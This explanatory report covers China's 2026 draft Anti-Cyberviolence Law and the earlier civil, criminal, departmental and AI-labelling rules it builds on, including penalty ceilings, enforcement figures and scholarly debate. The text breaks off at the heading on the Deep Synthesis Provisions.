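# China's July 2026 draft law on online violence and the earlier rules it builds on

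## How binding each kind of Chinese rule is

On 29 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law that it had written with other government departments. The draft has 60 articles in seven chapters. Xinhua's *反网络暴力法公开征求意见* (新华社, 2026) gave 28 August as the last day for public comment. If the legislature adopts the draft, it will be China's first law devoted to online abuse. Until then it binds nobody, and the existing rules on online abuse come from several bodies with very different powers to punish.

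### "Online violence" and "cyberbullying"

The Chinese term is 网络暴力 (*wangluo baoli*), literally "network violence", and it has no agreed English translation. Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) use "cyberbullying". The law firm CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026) uses "cyberviolence", and *China mulls law against cyber abuse* (2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, uses "cyber abuse". China Daily's earlier *Cyberbullying regulation on the way* (2023) translates the same term as "cyberbullying" in the headline and as both "cyberviolence" and "online violence" in the opening paragraph.

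The Chinese term for online violence is much wider than "cyberbullying", which headline writers probably like because English readers already know it. "Cyberbullying" suggests pupils tormenting a classmate, but Article 2 of the draft released by the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) covers concentrated or sustained attacks on individuals and organisations, so a company could be a victim. The draft does deal with children (Article 28, for example, would require a school to step in when a pupil suffers or commits online violence), but most of it concerns platforms, government departments, police and courts.

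The cases Chinese journalists cite are not school cases either. Cao (2026) describes two in *Draft law unveiled to combat cyberbullying*. In April 2026, a diving enthusiast in Guangdong province received ten days of administrative detention and a fine for repeatedly abusing the Olympic champion Quan Hongchan. In 2023, Zheng Linghua died after strangers attacked her online over her pink hair. She had posted a photograph of herself showing her postgraduate admission letter to her grandfather in his hospital bed, and other users reposted it with an invented story about an old man and his young wife.

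Chinese legal scholars had been using the broad sense for some time. Liu Yanhong, a professor of criminal justice at China University of Political Science and Law, described online violence as personal attacks through the internet, such as defamation, insult, incitement and the exposure of private matters. In *网络暴力治理的法治化转型及立法体系建构*, an article on building a body of law against online violence, Liu (刘, 2023) argues that such attacks injure a person's rights, disturb order online and typically involve a crowd. The involvement of a crowd distinguishes online violence from an ordinary quarrel between two users.

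### Who makes the rules

The CAC writes rules for online services and enforces them against the companies that run them. Under Article 6 of the draft law, it would coordinate work against online violence nationwide. The "cyberspace" in its name is a loose official translation of 网信. That word is short for "cybersecurity and informatization", according to an editor's note in DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), a translation from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

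The Ministry of Public Security is the police ministry. Chinese legal texts call the police "public security organs", and Article 6 would give them the job of fighting crimes of online violence.

The CAC can write a bill but not enact one, so the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC) would have to review and pass the draft law. The NPCSC is the smaller, permanent body of China's legislature, and it passes most national laws between the full congress's annual sessions.

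These bodies, together with the State Council (China's cabinet) and the top court and prosecutor's office, produce the kinds of document that matter for online violence:

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | Whom it binds | Administrative penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or the NPCSC | The Civil Code; the draft law, if adopted | Everyone, including ministries, police and courts | Any, including detention |
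| State Council regulation | The State Council | The regulation on protecting minors online | Companies, individuals and government departments | Any except limits on personal freedom |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or a ministry-level body such as the CAC | The 2024 Provisions on online violence | Companies and individuals in the field that the department regulates | Warnings, notices of criticism and limited fines |
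| Regulator's notice | The CAC or another department | The CAC's November 2022 notice on handling online violence | Local offices of the regulator and, in practice, platforms | None |
| Guidance from courts and prosecutors | The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, here with the police ministry | The 2023 Guiding Opinions on punishing online violence | Judges, prosecutors and police officers handling cases | None |

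A document's rank depends on who issued it and by what procedure, and its title is a poor guide to this. In December 2025 the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published draft "interim measures" on AI services that imitate human personality and hold emotional conversations with users. Article 1 names the higher-ranking texts on which the measures would be based: first laws such as the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law, then State Council regulations, including the one on protecting minors online. One of those regulations, on internet information services, is also titled "measures", although it ranks above the CAC's rules.

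Guidance from courts and prosecutors differs somewhat from the other rules because it explains how officials should apply existing laws. The top court, the top prosecutor's office and the police ministry took comments on their draft guidance until 25 June 2023 (Cao, 2023, *Top regulator fights against cyberbullying*). China Daily's *Draft guidelines against cyberbullying seek public feedback* reported that people who spread defamatory rumours with severe consequences would face the existing charge of defamation. People who organised "cybermanhunts", the hunting down and spreading of someone's personal details, would face the existing charge of infringing personal information. The draft gave prosecutors a clearer way to bring these charges but did not create any new duty for platforms backed by a fine.

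### What a ministry can and cannot punish

China's Administrative Penalty Law determines which bodies may create which penalties. An administrative penalty is a punishment that a government body imposes itself, without a criminal trial. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) lists penalties ranging from warnings to administrative detention, including fines, confiscation, the loss of a licence and the closure of a business. The 2021 text was still current in August 2025, according to the page *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature.

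Under Article 10, legislators may create any of these penalties, and only they may create one that restricts personal freedom. Article 11 lets the State Council create the others. A ministry's powers are much narrower and depend on which laws and State Council regulations already exist. Where a law or regulation already punishes the conduct, Article 13 allows the ministry only to fill in details, within the acts, types of penalty and range of amounts that the law or regulation sets. Where no law or regulation exists, the ministry may create a warning, a notice of criticism (a circulated reprimand) or a fine up to a limit set by the State Council, but not a power to revoke a licence or close a business.

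The State Council set the limits on 15 November 2021 in document No. 26 of that year, a notice on carrying out the revised penalty law (国务院, 2021). A ministry may ordinarily set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,800 at the July 2026 exchange rate. The limit rises to 200,000 yuan where the violation affects people's life and health, or financial safety, and has done harm. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to go higher. Even below the limit, a ministry may not exceed the fine that a law or regulation sets for similar conduct.

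In further guidance dated 9 February 2024, the State Council (国务院, 2024) told rule-makers to keep within the set limits and instructed departments to go on applying the 2021 notice. It also specified that if a law or regulation already penalizes some conduct but does not provide for a fine, a ministry may not add one.

In July 2023 the CAC published a draft departmental rule on online violence, the forerunner of the 2024 Provisions. Cao reported at the time that the draft would fine platforms between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if their slow response led to serious consequences for people's lives or health. The upper figure matches the State Council's higher ceiling, which applies to this kind of harm. The CAC could not have set a larger fine without special permission, even though 200,000 yuan is a very small sum for a large platform.

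The draft law sets a maximum fine of 10 million yuan for platforms, according to Du (2026), *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan*. That is fifty times the most the CAC could normally set by itself. The draft's other penalties include closing a website or app and revoking a licence.

The practical change is somewhat smaller than the multiple implies, because large fines were already possible where some law covered the conduct. A platform that breaks a departmental rule may break an existing law by the same act, and Article 29 of the penalty law provides that where several provisions impose a fine for one act, the heaviest applies. A law makes a real difference mainly for duties that regulators have written specifically for online violence and that appear in no higher-ranking text, since the ceiling matters most there.

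In a 2021 notice, the State Council treats fines in departmental rules as something of a stopgap, which a ministry sets first because regulation is urgently needed. Once such a rule has been in operation for a while, a ministry that wants to keep the fine, and thinks it belongs in a law or regulation, is to ask the State Council to propose a law or issue a regulation. The online violence rules fit that path, since a departmental rule took effect on 1 August 2024 and the draft law followed in July 2026. It is unclear whether the instruction influenced the drafting, which the CAC's announcement attributes only to existing legislative plans. CMS identifies the NPCSC's 2026 work plan as one of them.

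Notices rank lowest. Article 16 of the penalty law bars any document below the level of a rule from creating a penalty, and the State Council's 2021 notice declares any such penalty void. The same notice forbids departments to disguise a penalty as a "management measure". A platform that ignores a CAC notice on online violence can therefore be penalized only if its conduct also breaks a rule, regulation or law. Platforms still have good reason to comply, since the CAC also inspects them.

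### Courts, police and detention

The difference extends beyond money to detention, which only a law can authorize. No CAC rule could have been the basis for the ten days of detention in the Quan Hongchan case, however serious the abuse. CAC officials also could not have carried out the detention, because Article 18 of the penalty law gives that power only to the police and other bodies that a law names.

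A CAC rule can impose duties on platforms, but it also cannot bind courts, because Chinese courts do not answer to the State Council or its departments. Several articles of the draft law would impose duties that no departmental rule could. Article 26 would require police to go out promptly when a victim reports being in physical danger. Article 37 would require courts to accept certain applications for a personality-rights injunction, an order to stop an infringement of reputation, privacy or similar rights before a full trial. In private prosecutions, which are criminal cases that victims bring themselves, Article 41 would require the court to have the police help a victim who has real difficulty producing evidence. For a victim attacked by many anonymous accounts, this help could matter more than the size of a platform's fine.

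Supporters of the draft emphasize its legal rank. Liu argued in 2023 that the existing provisions were scattered and poorly coordinated, with gaps in responsibilities, sanctions and remedies, and called for a dedicated law with supporting rules beneath it. Two days after the draft appeared, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, similarly told the state broadcaster that the law would supply dedicated legislation of high rank and draw together rules now spread over many texts (CCTV News, *为网暴“划红线” 首部专门性法律将填补哪些治理空白*, 央视新闻, 2026). China had enacted more than 180 internet-related laws and regulations by December 2025, according to the CAC's count in Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026).

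If passed, the law would still rely on lower-ranking documents. Article 15 of the draft would have platforms sort abusive content according to classification standards that the CAC is to write with other departments. Article 13 refers platforms to "relevant state provisions" for the databases they must build to recognise online violence, and for the labels on AI-generated content. The law would set the duties and penalties, but what moderators must look for would still depend largely on texts that the CAC can write and revise without going back to the NPCSC.

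## 2020–2024: online violence gets its own departmental rule

Before the CAC wrote a rule on online violence, victims had to rely on general laws about insults, lies and invasions of privacy. Those laws gave victims a fair number of rights, but these were hard to use because the laws were mostly written for cases with one victim and one known wrongdoer. The victim of an online pile-on may face thousands of strangers identified only by account names.

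### The Civil Code and the Criminal Law

China's legislature adopted the Civil Code in May 2020, and it took effect at the start of 2021. The Code protects reputation, privacy, likeness and similar interests as "personality rights", and a victim can sue for damages and an apology. Its provisions on likeness expressly cover images forged with information technology, so the target of a face-swapped video had a civil claim two years before the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect.

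Because lawsuits are slow, the Code also offers notice and takedown. A victim can send the platform a notice with their real identity and initial evidence of the infringement. The platform must forward the notice to the user who posted the material and take necessary measures, such as deleting the post. If it fails to act in time, it shares liability for the additional harm.

This procedure works much better against a single offending post than against many people posting. The news magazine 新民周刊 (2023) described the wife of an internet celebrity who complained to a platform about videos that infringed her image rights. The platform deleted the videos, but new accounts posted others.

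A victim could also ask a court for a personality-rights injunction under Article 997. The applicant needs evidence that someone is infringing these rights or is about to, and that the harm will be hard to repair unless the court acts promptly. According to 新民周刊, applications took so long that reporting a post to the platform often made more sense. An injunction was worth seeking mainly when the platform refused to delete a post because its legality was disputed. Zhu Wei, a communication-law researcher at China University of Political Science and Law, told the magazine that victims did ask for injunctions but the courts were the obstacle.

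Article 246 of the Criminal Law makes serious insult and defamation crimes, punishable by up to three years in prison, but the victim normally had to bring the case. Zhou Jiahai, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, explained why at a press conference in September 2023, published as *“两高一部”相关部门负责人就依法惩治网络暴力指导意见答记者问* (2023). These offences, he said, traditionally arose between acquaintances, usually after a quarrel. Leaving the decision to the victim protected their privacy and gave the two sides a chance to repair their relationship.

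That reasoning makes little sense when the attackers are strangers. Victims also had to identify the attackers and collect the evidence themselves, and Zhou acknowledged that many cases came to nothing as a result. The Criminal Law allowed the state to prosecute insult or defamation that seriously harmed social order and national interests, but it did not specify when online abuse met that standard.

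A case in Hangzhou showed how the exception could work. In 2020, two men secretly filmed a woman collecting a parcel and spread an invented story that she was having an affair. One topic about the case on the microblogging platform Weibo drew 470 million views. The case began as a private prosecution, and the state then took it over. Li Wenfeng, an official at the Supreme People's Procuratorate, said at the same press conference that the state did so because the men had picked their victim at random, so anyone could have been the target, and because a private citizen could hardly have gathered evidence that met the criminal standard.

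For abuse that fell short of a crime, the police could impose administrative penalties, but these were light. Liu pointed out in 2023 that even relatively serious insult, defamation or exposure of private matters carried at most ten days' detention and a fine of 500 yuan.

### Doxxing and deep learning in the 2020 content rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already had a general rule on online content, the *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), which took effect on 1 March 2020. The provisions divide undesirable content into illegal information, which platforms may not spread, and "harmful" information, which platforms must prevent and resist. Insults, defamation and invasions of privacy count as illegal, and Article 21 forbids users and platforms from using the internet to threaten people.

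China Daily's *China issues new regulation targeting cyberbullying* described these rules as a ban on "cyberbullying, human flesh searches, deepfakes and other illegal activities". "Human flesh search" is a literal translation of 人肉搜索, the older Chinese term for doxxing. However, the Chinese text of the rules contains none of these terms and covers doxxing only through general references to privacy.

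Article 23 comes closest to covering deepfakes. It forbids using "deep learning, virtual reality" and other new technologies for activities that laws or State Council regulations already prohibit, which makes it nearly circular. It also sets no penalty of its own, and Article 38 refers officials to existing laws and regulations. The newspaper's summary probably reflects what officials hoped these general clauses would cover.

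The rules were more specific about procedure. Article 16 required platforms to offer an easily visible way to complain, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome. On paper, platforms therefore had to answer victims' complaints even before the deaths that made online violence a national issue. Article 15 required a credit system for user accounts, so that an account's record would affect the services it received.

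### Two deaths and the November 2022 notice

Liu Xuezhou, a teenager whose birth parents had sold him as a baby, used the internet to look for them. He found them and then fell out with them, and strangers attacked him online over the dispute. He died by suicide in January 2022.

Zhou Zhaocheng, a lawyer in the case, told 新民周刊 that some of the abuse looked mass-produced, by people who used technical means to drive up attention they could turn into money. Zhou added that in many online violence cases, several accounts shared one IP address. Some of the apparent crowd may therefore be a few people with many accounts, and a few organisers are much easier to punish under the law than thousands of individual users.

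Zheng Linghua's photograph with her grandfather went online in July 2022. Strangers abused her over her pink hair and ignored her requests to delete their comments. She also complained to the platform, without success. Global Times reported that she had collected evidence and sought a legal remedy, but that the people behind the accounts could not be found. Her lawyer confirmed that she died on 23 January 2023 and had been in hospital with depression, according to China Daily. She had tried most of the remedies the law offered, but they all required either the platform's cooperation or an identifiable attacker.

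The CAC had begun to act before her death. In April 2022 it launched a campaign against online violence. China Daily's *Creating a clean cyberspace to deal with online violence* (2022) called the campaign badly needed after people whose personal details had become public during the pandemic were abused. A notice to platforms followed on 4 November 2022 (Digital Policy Alert, *Implemented Notice on Effectively Strengthening the Governance of Cyber Violence*). *Tougher action urged against online bullying* (Cao, 2022) reported that the notice came soon after a teacher in Henan province died of a heart attack. Intruders had entered the teacher's online class and shouted abuse.

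The notice told platforms to set up early-warning systems and respond faster to reports. It also introduced "one-click" protection (一键防暴), a single setting that users under attack could use to keep strangers out instead of blocking accounts one by one. A separate quick channel would help victims save evidence. Platforms could mute or close attackers' accounts, stop the attackers from registering new ones, and report illegal conduct to the police.

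One-click protection helps with the most immediate problem, the flood of messages on the victim's own screen. It does much less about what strangers post on their own accounts, where others can still read it. A false story like the one about Zheng could keep spreading after she turned on the setting.

Liu criticised the notice as vague because it did not make clear whether platforms had to monitor online violence from beginning to end, or what liability they would face for failing to do so. A notice cannot create a penalty, so the CAC would have needed to issue a higher-level document to settle the question of liability.

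Zhou Zhaocheng, a lawyer who worked on these cases, thought the notice was far from sufficient. In 2023 he suggested a points system, under which users would lose points for abusive posts and could not start again under a new name. The CAC had required platforms to have a similar account credit system since March 2020, but they had probably done little to implement it if he was still asking for one three years later.

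### The 2023 Guiding Opinions

The top court, the top prosecutor's office and the police ministry approached the problem from the side of punishment. They signed *关于依法惩治网络暴力违法犯罪的指导意见* (2023), the Guiding Opinions, on 20 September 2023 and released them five days later. As Zhou Jiahai explained, online violence is not a separate offence in Chinese law. It is a collection of different offences, and the Opinions match each form of abuse to an existing crime:

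| Conduct | Crime | Criminal Law |
|---|---|---|
| Making up or spreading rumours that damage someone's reputation, in serious cases | Defamation | Article 246 |
| Publicly insulting someone through wanton abuse, malicious smears or exposure of private matters, in serious cases | Insult | Article 246 |
| Organising a doxxing campaign, illegally collecting personal information and publishing it to an unspecified audience, in serious cases | Infringing citizens' personal information | Article 253-1 |
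| Using public accounts to spread illegal material connected with online violence in order to win attention or traffic | Illegal use of information networks | Article 287-1 |
| As a service provider, leaving such material up after a regulator's order to correct the failure, so that it spreads widely or has other serious results | Refusing to perform network security duties | Article 286-1 |

If an act fits more than one crime, the court applies the one with the heavier punishment. Zhou gave the example of a person who spreads lies about someone and then demands money to stop, which can be both defamation and extortion. Conduct too minor for any of these crimes can still lead to an administrative penalty.

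A company commits the platform offence only if it responds slowly and also refuses to comply with a regulator's order. The June 2023 draft, as quoted by 新民周刊, set a higher threshold, covering only providers that ignored online violence in order to attract attention or traffic. The final text dropped this motive but narrowed the material covered from online violence information in general to information connected with unlawful or criminal online violence.

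#### Whom to punish in a crowd

Chinese officials and scholars often cite the saying 法不责众, roughly "the law does not punish the many". The Opinions call this a mistaken tendency and tell police, prosecutors and courts to focus on repeat offenders and people who maliciously start, organise or inflame attacks.

Liu illustrated the tendency with one of the cases that the Beijing Internet Court published in August 2023. A user surnamed Sun had sent abusive private messages to an influencer, also surnamed Liu, and to the influencer's family. The influencer responded by posting screenshots of the messages with Sun's photograph and account name, and other users joined in with insults. Only the influencer was held civilly liable. The users who had written the insults faced neither a civil claim nor an administrative penalty, although the law allowed both.

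Focusing on ringleaders is practical, but it leaves open what to do with everyone else. In *网络暴力犯罪处罚范围的教义学建构*, Li Bencan (李本灿, 2025), a law professor at Wuhan University, proposes making ordinary participants liable once the quantity of abuse is large enough, much as courts add up sums of money in other crimes. Li rejects treating online violence as a "cumulative offence", in which each small contribution is punishable because the contributions together cause serious harm. Li argues that such reasoning is appropriate only for major collective interests, such as human survival or a functioning economy, while online violence mainly harms individuals. Li's approach seems fairer, since a person who posts one cruel joke is not held responsible for ten thousand others.

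#### Deep synthesis as a ground for heavier punishment

Item 8 of the Opinions lists five circumstances that call for heavier punishment:

- targeting minors or disabled people
- organising paid posters or other people to carry out the attack
- inventing sexual stories that violate someone's dignity
- publishing illegal information with generative AI technology such as "deep synthesis"
- starting or organising the attack as a service provider

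The fourth ground brought AI, which the CAC had recently begun to regulate, into the criminal handling of online violence nearly three years before the draft law. China Daily reported that the June version covered the use of deepfake technology to publish illegal or harmful information contrary to public order and morals. The final version added generative AI and dropped harmful information, leaving only illegal content.

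Using AI is a ground for heavier punishment only if a prosecutor proves defamation, insult or some other offence. Under the Criminal Law, "heavier punishment" means a heavier sentence within the normal range, so the maximum for defamation and insult remains three years, even if the offender has made a convincing fake video.

It may have mattered more for police priorities. Sun Ping, of the police ministry's legal affairs bureau, said officers would concentrate on several kinds of cases, including those involving deep synthesis, attacks on minors, and attacks by paid posters.

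#### Evidence and state prosecution

In a private prosecution for online insult or defamation, Article 246 already allowed a court to ask the police for help if it found that the victim had real difficulty producing evidence. The Opinions then require the police to identify the people responsible promptly and collect evidence of how far the material spread and what effects it had. Platforms must give the police technical support. If the evidence meets the standard for a private prosecution, the court must open the case, and if the police cannot obtain such evidence, they must explain why to the court in writing.

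This helps a victim who has just a list of account names, but only after the victim has gone to court and the judge has agreed that the help is necessary. Liu complained that the June draft had no solution for victims who could not identify a defendant. The duty in the final text to identify the attackers at least partly addresses that complaint.

The Opinions also define when online insult or defamation seriously endangers social order, so that the state should prosecute. Apart from a catch-all clause, there are four situations, and each also requires a very bad effect on society:

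- The abuse has serious consequences, such as the mental breakdown or suicide of the victim or a close relative.
- The attacker picks an ordinary member of the public at random, and the material spreads widely, draws a large number of vulgar or malicious comments and seriously disrupts order online.
- The attacker insults or defames several people, or does so repeatedly.
- The attacker organises others to spread large amounts of abuse across several platforms.

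The second situation closely follows the Hangzhou case. When a case meets the test, the police must open an investigation promptly. If the victim has already begun a private prosecution, the court ends it and sends the material to the police. The victim can then take part in the state's case. If the police find a crime that does not meet the test, they can tell the victim to bring a private prosecution.

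Private prosecution had left the decision to prosecute with the person whose reputation was at stake. A broader test for state prosecution spares victims from having to bring a case themselves, which they often could not do, but it also gives police more occasions to decide that harsh speech about someone threatens social order.

#### Criticism, injunctions and public-interest suits

Under Item 10, a person who reports someone else's crime or misconduct online does not commit defamation unless they deliberately invented the facts or knowingly spread invented ones. Comments and criticism, even if one-sided or somewhat extreme, do not amount to insult unless they are wanton abuse or malicious smears.

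新民周刊 reported public worries about a chilling effect when the draft appeared, and item 10 addresses them. Its protection for people who report misconduct is fairly strong, because it depends on whether the speaker knew the claim was false. Criticism is less protected, because the Opinions offer no test for telling an extreme comment from a malicious smear, so the officers and judges handling the case decide.

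The Opinions did less for injunctions. Item 15 repeats the conditions in Article 997 and provides that courts "may" grant one. Zhu had hoped the document would revive Article 997, which Zhu called a sleeping article, but Item 15 does not oblige reluctant courts to grant injunctions. Prosecutors, however, gained a clear basis for public-interest lawsuits, which are civil cases they bring on society's behalf. They can sue over online violence that harms the public interest and sue platforms that fail to deal with it.

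### From the July 2023 draft to the 2024 Provisions

The Guiding Opinions dealt mainly with what happens after an attack. To make platforms act earlier, the CAC published a draft departmental rule on 7 July 2023 and took comments until 6 August. Cao wrote at the time that the draft required operators to strengthen checks on livestreams and short videos, publish their rules for users and regularly report on their work against online violence.

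The final version, the 2024 Provisions, came out nearly a year later. The CAC adopted them on 25 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CAC Regulations on the Governance of Online Violence Information*. It issued them in June 2024 jointly with the police ministry, the culture and tourism ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Xinhua's *China's cyber abuse regulation to take effect in August* (2024) reports that they have 34 articles in seven chapters. They have been in force since 1 August 2024.

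#### The definition

The 2024 Provisions define "online violence information", the content that platforms must deal with, rather than online violence as conduct. China Justice Observer's *China Issues New Regulations to Combat Cyber Violence* (2024) gives the definition in English, which covers illegal and harmful content that people collectively publish against an individual in text, images, audio, video or other forms. The content must include insults, defamation, incitement of hatred, intimidation or invasion of privacy, or else accusation, ridicule, humiliation or discrimination that affects the victim's mental and physical health.

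The definition requires a collective attack, so an isolated rude comment doesn't count. The same comment can count once it is part of a concentrated attack. This makes single posts hard to judge, because a moderator has to look at what others are posting about the same person. The definition covers only attacks on individuals, whereas the 2026 draft law would also protect organisations.

The final definition was wider than the July 2023 draft's in at least one respect. In the draft, as China Daily described it, demeaning or discriminatory content and malicious speculation counted only if they "seriously" affected the victim's health. The final text dropped "seriously". It also replaced malicious speculation with accusation and ridicule, and added intimidation and incitement of hatred.

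Accusation and ridicule are common forms of criticism, so the 2024 Provisions are not easy to reconcile with item 10 of the Guiding Opinions. A court may find that a one-sided attack on a public figure is neither insult nor defamation, but a platform may still have to treat it as harmful information if many users join in and it affects the target's health. A platform that acts too slowly risks trouble with the regulator, so it has good reason to delete posts in doubtful cases. Li Bencan's concern about platforms also applies here. Li accepts that they have a duty to act, but would limit their criminal liability for inaction to what is necessary, possible and reasonable to expect, partly to protect free expression.

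#### Monitoring and early warning

Platforms must verify users' real identities and refuse service to people who will not provide them. They must also build a database of the typical features of online violence, a library of sample cases and an early-warning model. *治理网络暴力,有“规”更要有“矩”* (Yang Shihao 杨世豪, 2024), a commentary on the new rule, singles out these duties. The warning model must use signals such as the kind of event, the target, the number of participants and the volume of complaints. This suits the definition, because a sudden concentration of posts about one person is easier to detect than malice in any single post.

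The 2024 Provisions treat AI as a tool for moderators. Platforms are to use AI and big data alongside human reviewers to find abuse, according to China Daily's *Regulation to target online insults, rumors* (2024). Their definition of online violence can also cover AI-made abuse, since it includes images, audio and video however they were produced. A deepfake posted as part of a mass attack would therefore count, on the same terms as an edited photograph.

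When a platform finds a risk of online violence, it must respond to public concern, encourage users to behave civilly and act against abnormal accounts. For such accounts, China Justice Observer lists renewed identity checks, pop-up prompts, violation warnings and traffic limits. If views, searches, comments or complaints about the material rise sharply, the platform must also tell the authorities. *New regulation requires internet service providers to take urgent measures against cyberbullying* (Cao, 2024) explained that platforms must deal urgently with online violence that has already appeared and report serious cases to the police.

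#### Protection tools and penalties

The 2024 Provisions turned much of the 2022 notice into binding duties. Platforms must let users accept private messages only from friends, or refuse all of them, according to Xinhua's *China to enforce cyber abuse regulations* (2024). The Provisions only encourage tools that filter messages automatically or by keywords the user chooses. Platforms must also help users save evidence quickly. If this duty had worked as intended in 2022, it would have helped someone in Zheng's position, though it would not by itself have identified the attackers.

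The 2024 Provisions make platforms primarily responsible for managing online content, according to Caixin's *China Rolls Out New Rules for Online Sites to Curb Cyberbullying* (2024). The July 2023 draft had set fines for violations no higher than the CAC's 200,000-yuan ceiling. With fines that small, a departmental rule depends more on the regulator's inspections and its other powers over these companies.

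### How many people the authorities punished

Enforcement figures are incomplete, and most predate the 2024 Provisions. Li Wenfeng reported in September 2023 that prosecutors had charged 415 people with insult or defamation since 2019, fewer than 100 a year in a country with more than a billion internet users. Over the same period, prosecutors charged more than 36,000 people with infringing personal information.

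Neither number measures online violence directly. The 415 include offline cases and leave out private prosecutions, the normal route at the time. The personal-information figure is much larger partly because the crime also covers the theft and sale of data for fraud or marketing. The gap still suggests that prosecutors found it far easier to pursue the misuse of data than attacks on a person's reputation, though a victim may suffer both at once.

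Police reported that in online violence cases during a summer 2023 campaign, they detained 35 criminal suspects, gave 57 people administrative penalties and reprimanded 472. More than four in five people received only a reprimand. This is consistent with concentrating on ringleaders, but it also means that most participants risked very little.

From June 2023 to June 2024, prosecutors brought 1,772 cases against 3,768 people for infringing personal information through the internet, according to China Daily's *Top procuratorate targets online defamation and privacy violations*. This period includes the first nine months of the Guiding Opinions. The figure covers only internet cases, so comparing it with the earlier total would not show whether the Opinions led to more prosecutions.

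### Early calls for a dedicated law

In March 2023, Li Dongsheng, the founder and chairman of the electronics company TCL and a deputy to the National People's Congress, proposed a law against online violence. According to Global Times, he argued that abuse kept recurring despite repeated bans because China had no precise definition of online violence, no workable judicial interpretation and no specific law. He also wanted a technical model to recognise online violence and help with evidence, and a blacklist that would suspend the accounts of people and organisations that broke the rules.

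Liu Yanhong made the fuller legal case later that year, shortly before the final Guiding Opinions appeared. Liu's main complaint was that existing law required officials to separate the insults, rumours and doxxing in an attack and judge each under its own provision. Some forms of abuse fitted no provision, while in other cases officials might punish the same facts twice. Nobody assessed the attack as a whole, although the harm to the victim came from everything happening at once.

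Liu also warned that the several agencies handling different parts of online violence might compete for cases during a campaign and pass them to one another once it ended. Liu wanted a law that gave the CAC a clearer leading role and set out each department's powers and duties.

Liu considered the existing penalties too light to deter anyone, yet also thought that China relied too heavily on criminal law and too little on prevention and civil remedies. The two views are compatible if the law reserves prison for people at the core of an attack, as Liu proposed. Organisers, repeat offenders and active participants would face criminal liability, while Liu preferred milder measures for everyone else. A victim's suicide, self-harm or mental illness would lead to a heavier sentence.

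Liu pointed to the laws on organised crime (2021) and on telecom and online fraud (2022) as models. Each combines civil, administrative and criminal provisions on one social problem in a single text. The fraud law, for instance, requires banks to stop suspicious payments urgently. Liu thought such a specialised duty would have been unlikely to emerge from general laws on banking or crime.

The comparison only partly supports Liu's case. The 2024 Provisions included much of what Liu wanted from platforms, such as content filters, detection models and early warnings, because a ministry could require these without a new law. Liu's plan needed the legislature only to reorganise the work of the police and the courts and to raise the penalties in the Criminal Law.

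Scholars also disagreed about how much such a law should cover. Liu favoured the broadest available definition of online violence, including abuse the victim never notices. Li Bencan wanted a more limited concept that courts can translate into specific crimes. The choice depends partly on the law's consequences, because a broad definition does less damage in a law about victim support and early warnings than in one that sends people to prison.

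Liu suggested that the State Council first issue a regulation on preventing online violence, to gain experience before the legislature wrote a law. The CAC's departmental rule served that purpose instead, and CMS describes the 2026 draft law as building on it.

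## 2022–2025: rules on deepfakes, generative AI and labels

While the CAC was working out how platforms should handle online violence, it was also regulating technology that can produce a convincing fake picture of a real person. It issued four sets of rules between the end of 2021 and March 2025, each with other departments. The rules cover tools and content in general, including many misuses besides abuse of individuals. They matter to someone attacked with a fabricated image because they determine who must label the image, who keeps a record of its maker and who must answer a complaint.

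| Rules | In force since | Whom they mainly bind | Heaviest penalty they create themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | 1 March 2022 | Services that recommend, rank or generate content | Suspension of updates and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | 10 January 2023 | Providers of tools that generate or alter media, and their technical suppliers | None |
| Generative AI Measures | 15 August 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service |
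| Labelling Measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | None |

### Recommendation algorithms

An abusive post can do much more harm when a platform shows it to people who were not looking for it. The CAC and three other departments addressed this in *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the algorithm rules. The rules apply to any online service in mainland China that uses algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate what users see.

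Article 9 requires a platform that finds illegal information to stop distributing it immediately, remove it, keep records and report it to the authorities. Insults and defamation are illegal under the CAC's 2020 content rules, so Article 9 covers much of online violence. Under Article 10, platforms may not add keywords from illegal or harmful information to the profiles they build of users' interests, or use them as tags for recommending content. For example, a platform may not record that a user likes reading insults about a particular singer and then recommend more of them.

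Article 14 forbids platforms to use algorithms to register fake accounts, generate fake likes and comments, or manipulate lists of trending topics. Its effect on organised abuse is limited because it binds only the company that runs the recommendation service, not, for example, a marketing firm with hundreds of accounts on someone else's platform. Article 12 encourages platforms to filter out duplicate content and space out similar posts, which could help slow a pile-on, but it does not require them to do so.

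Under Article 31, a platform that breaks the rules on user profiles, fake engagement or complaint channels can receive a warning. If it refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. These penalties apply only where no law or State Council regulation already covers the violation. Article 32 creates no penalty for leaving illegal posts up or pushing harmful content to children. It refers officials to other laws and rules, probably because the Cybersecurity Law already punishes companies that fail to stop prohibited information.

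An earlier version of Article 10 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* barred "discriminatory or biased user tags". The final version dropped this ban, according to Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), who translated the text and listed its main changes.

Article 9 also contains an early labelling duty, which requires a platform that discovers unlabelled synthetic content to label it before distributing it further. A platform that refuses can face the fine under Article 31.

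### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

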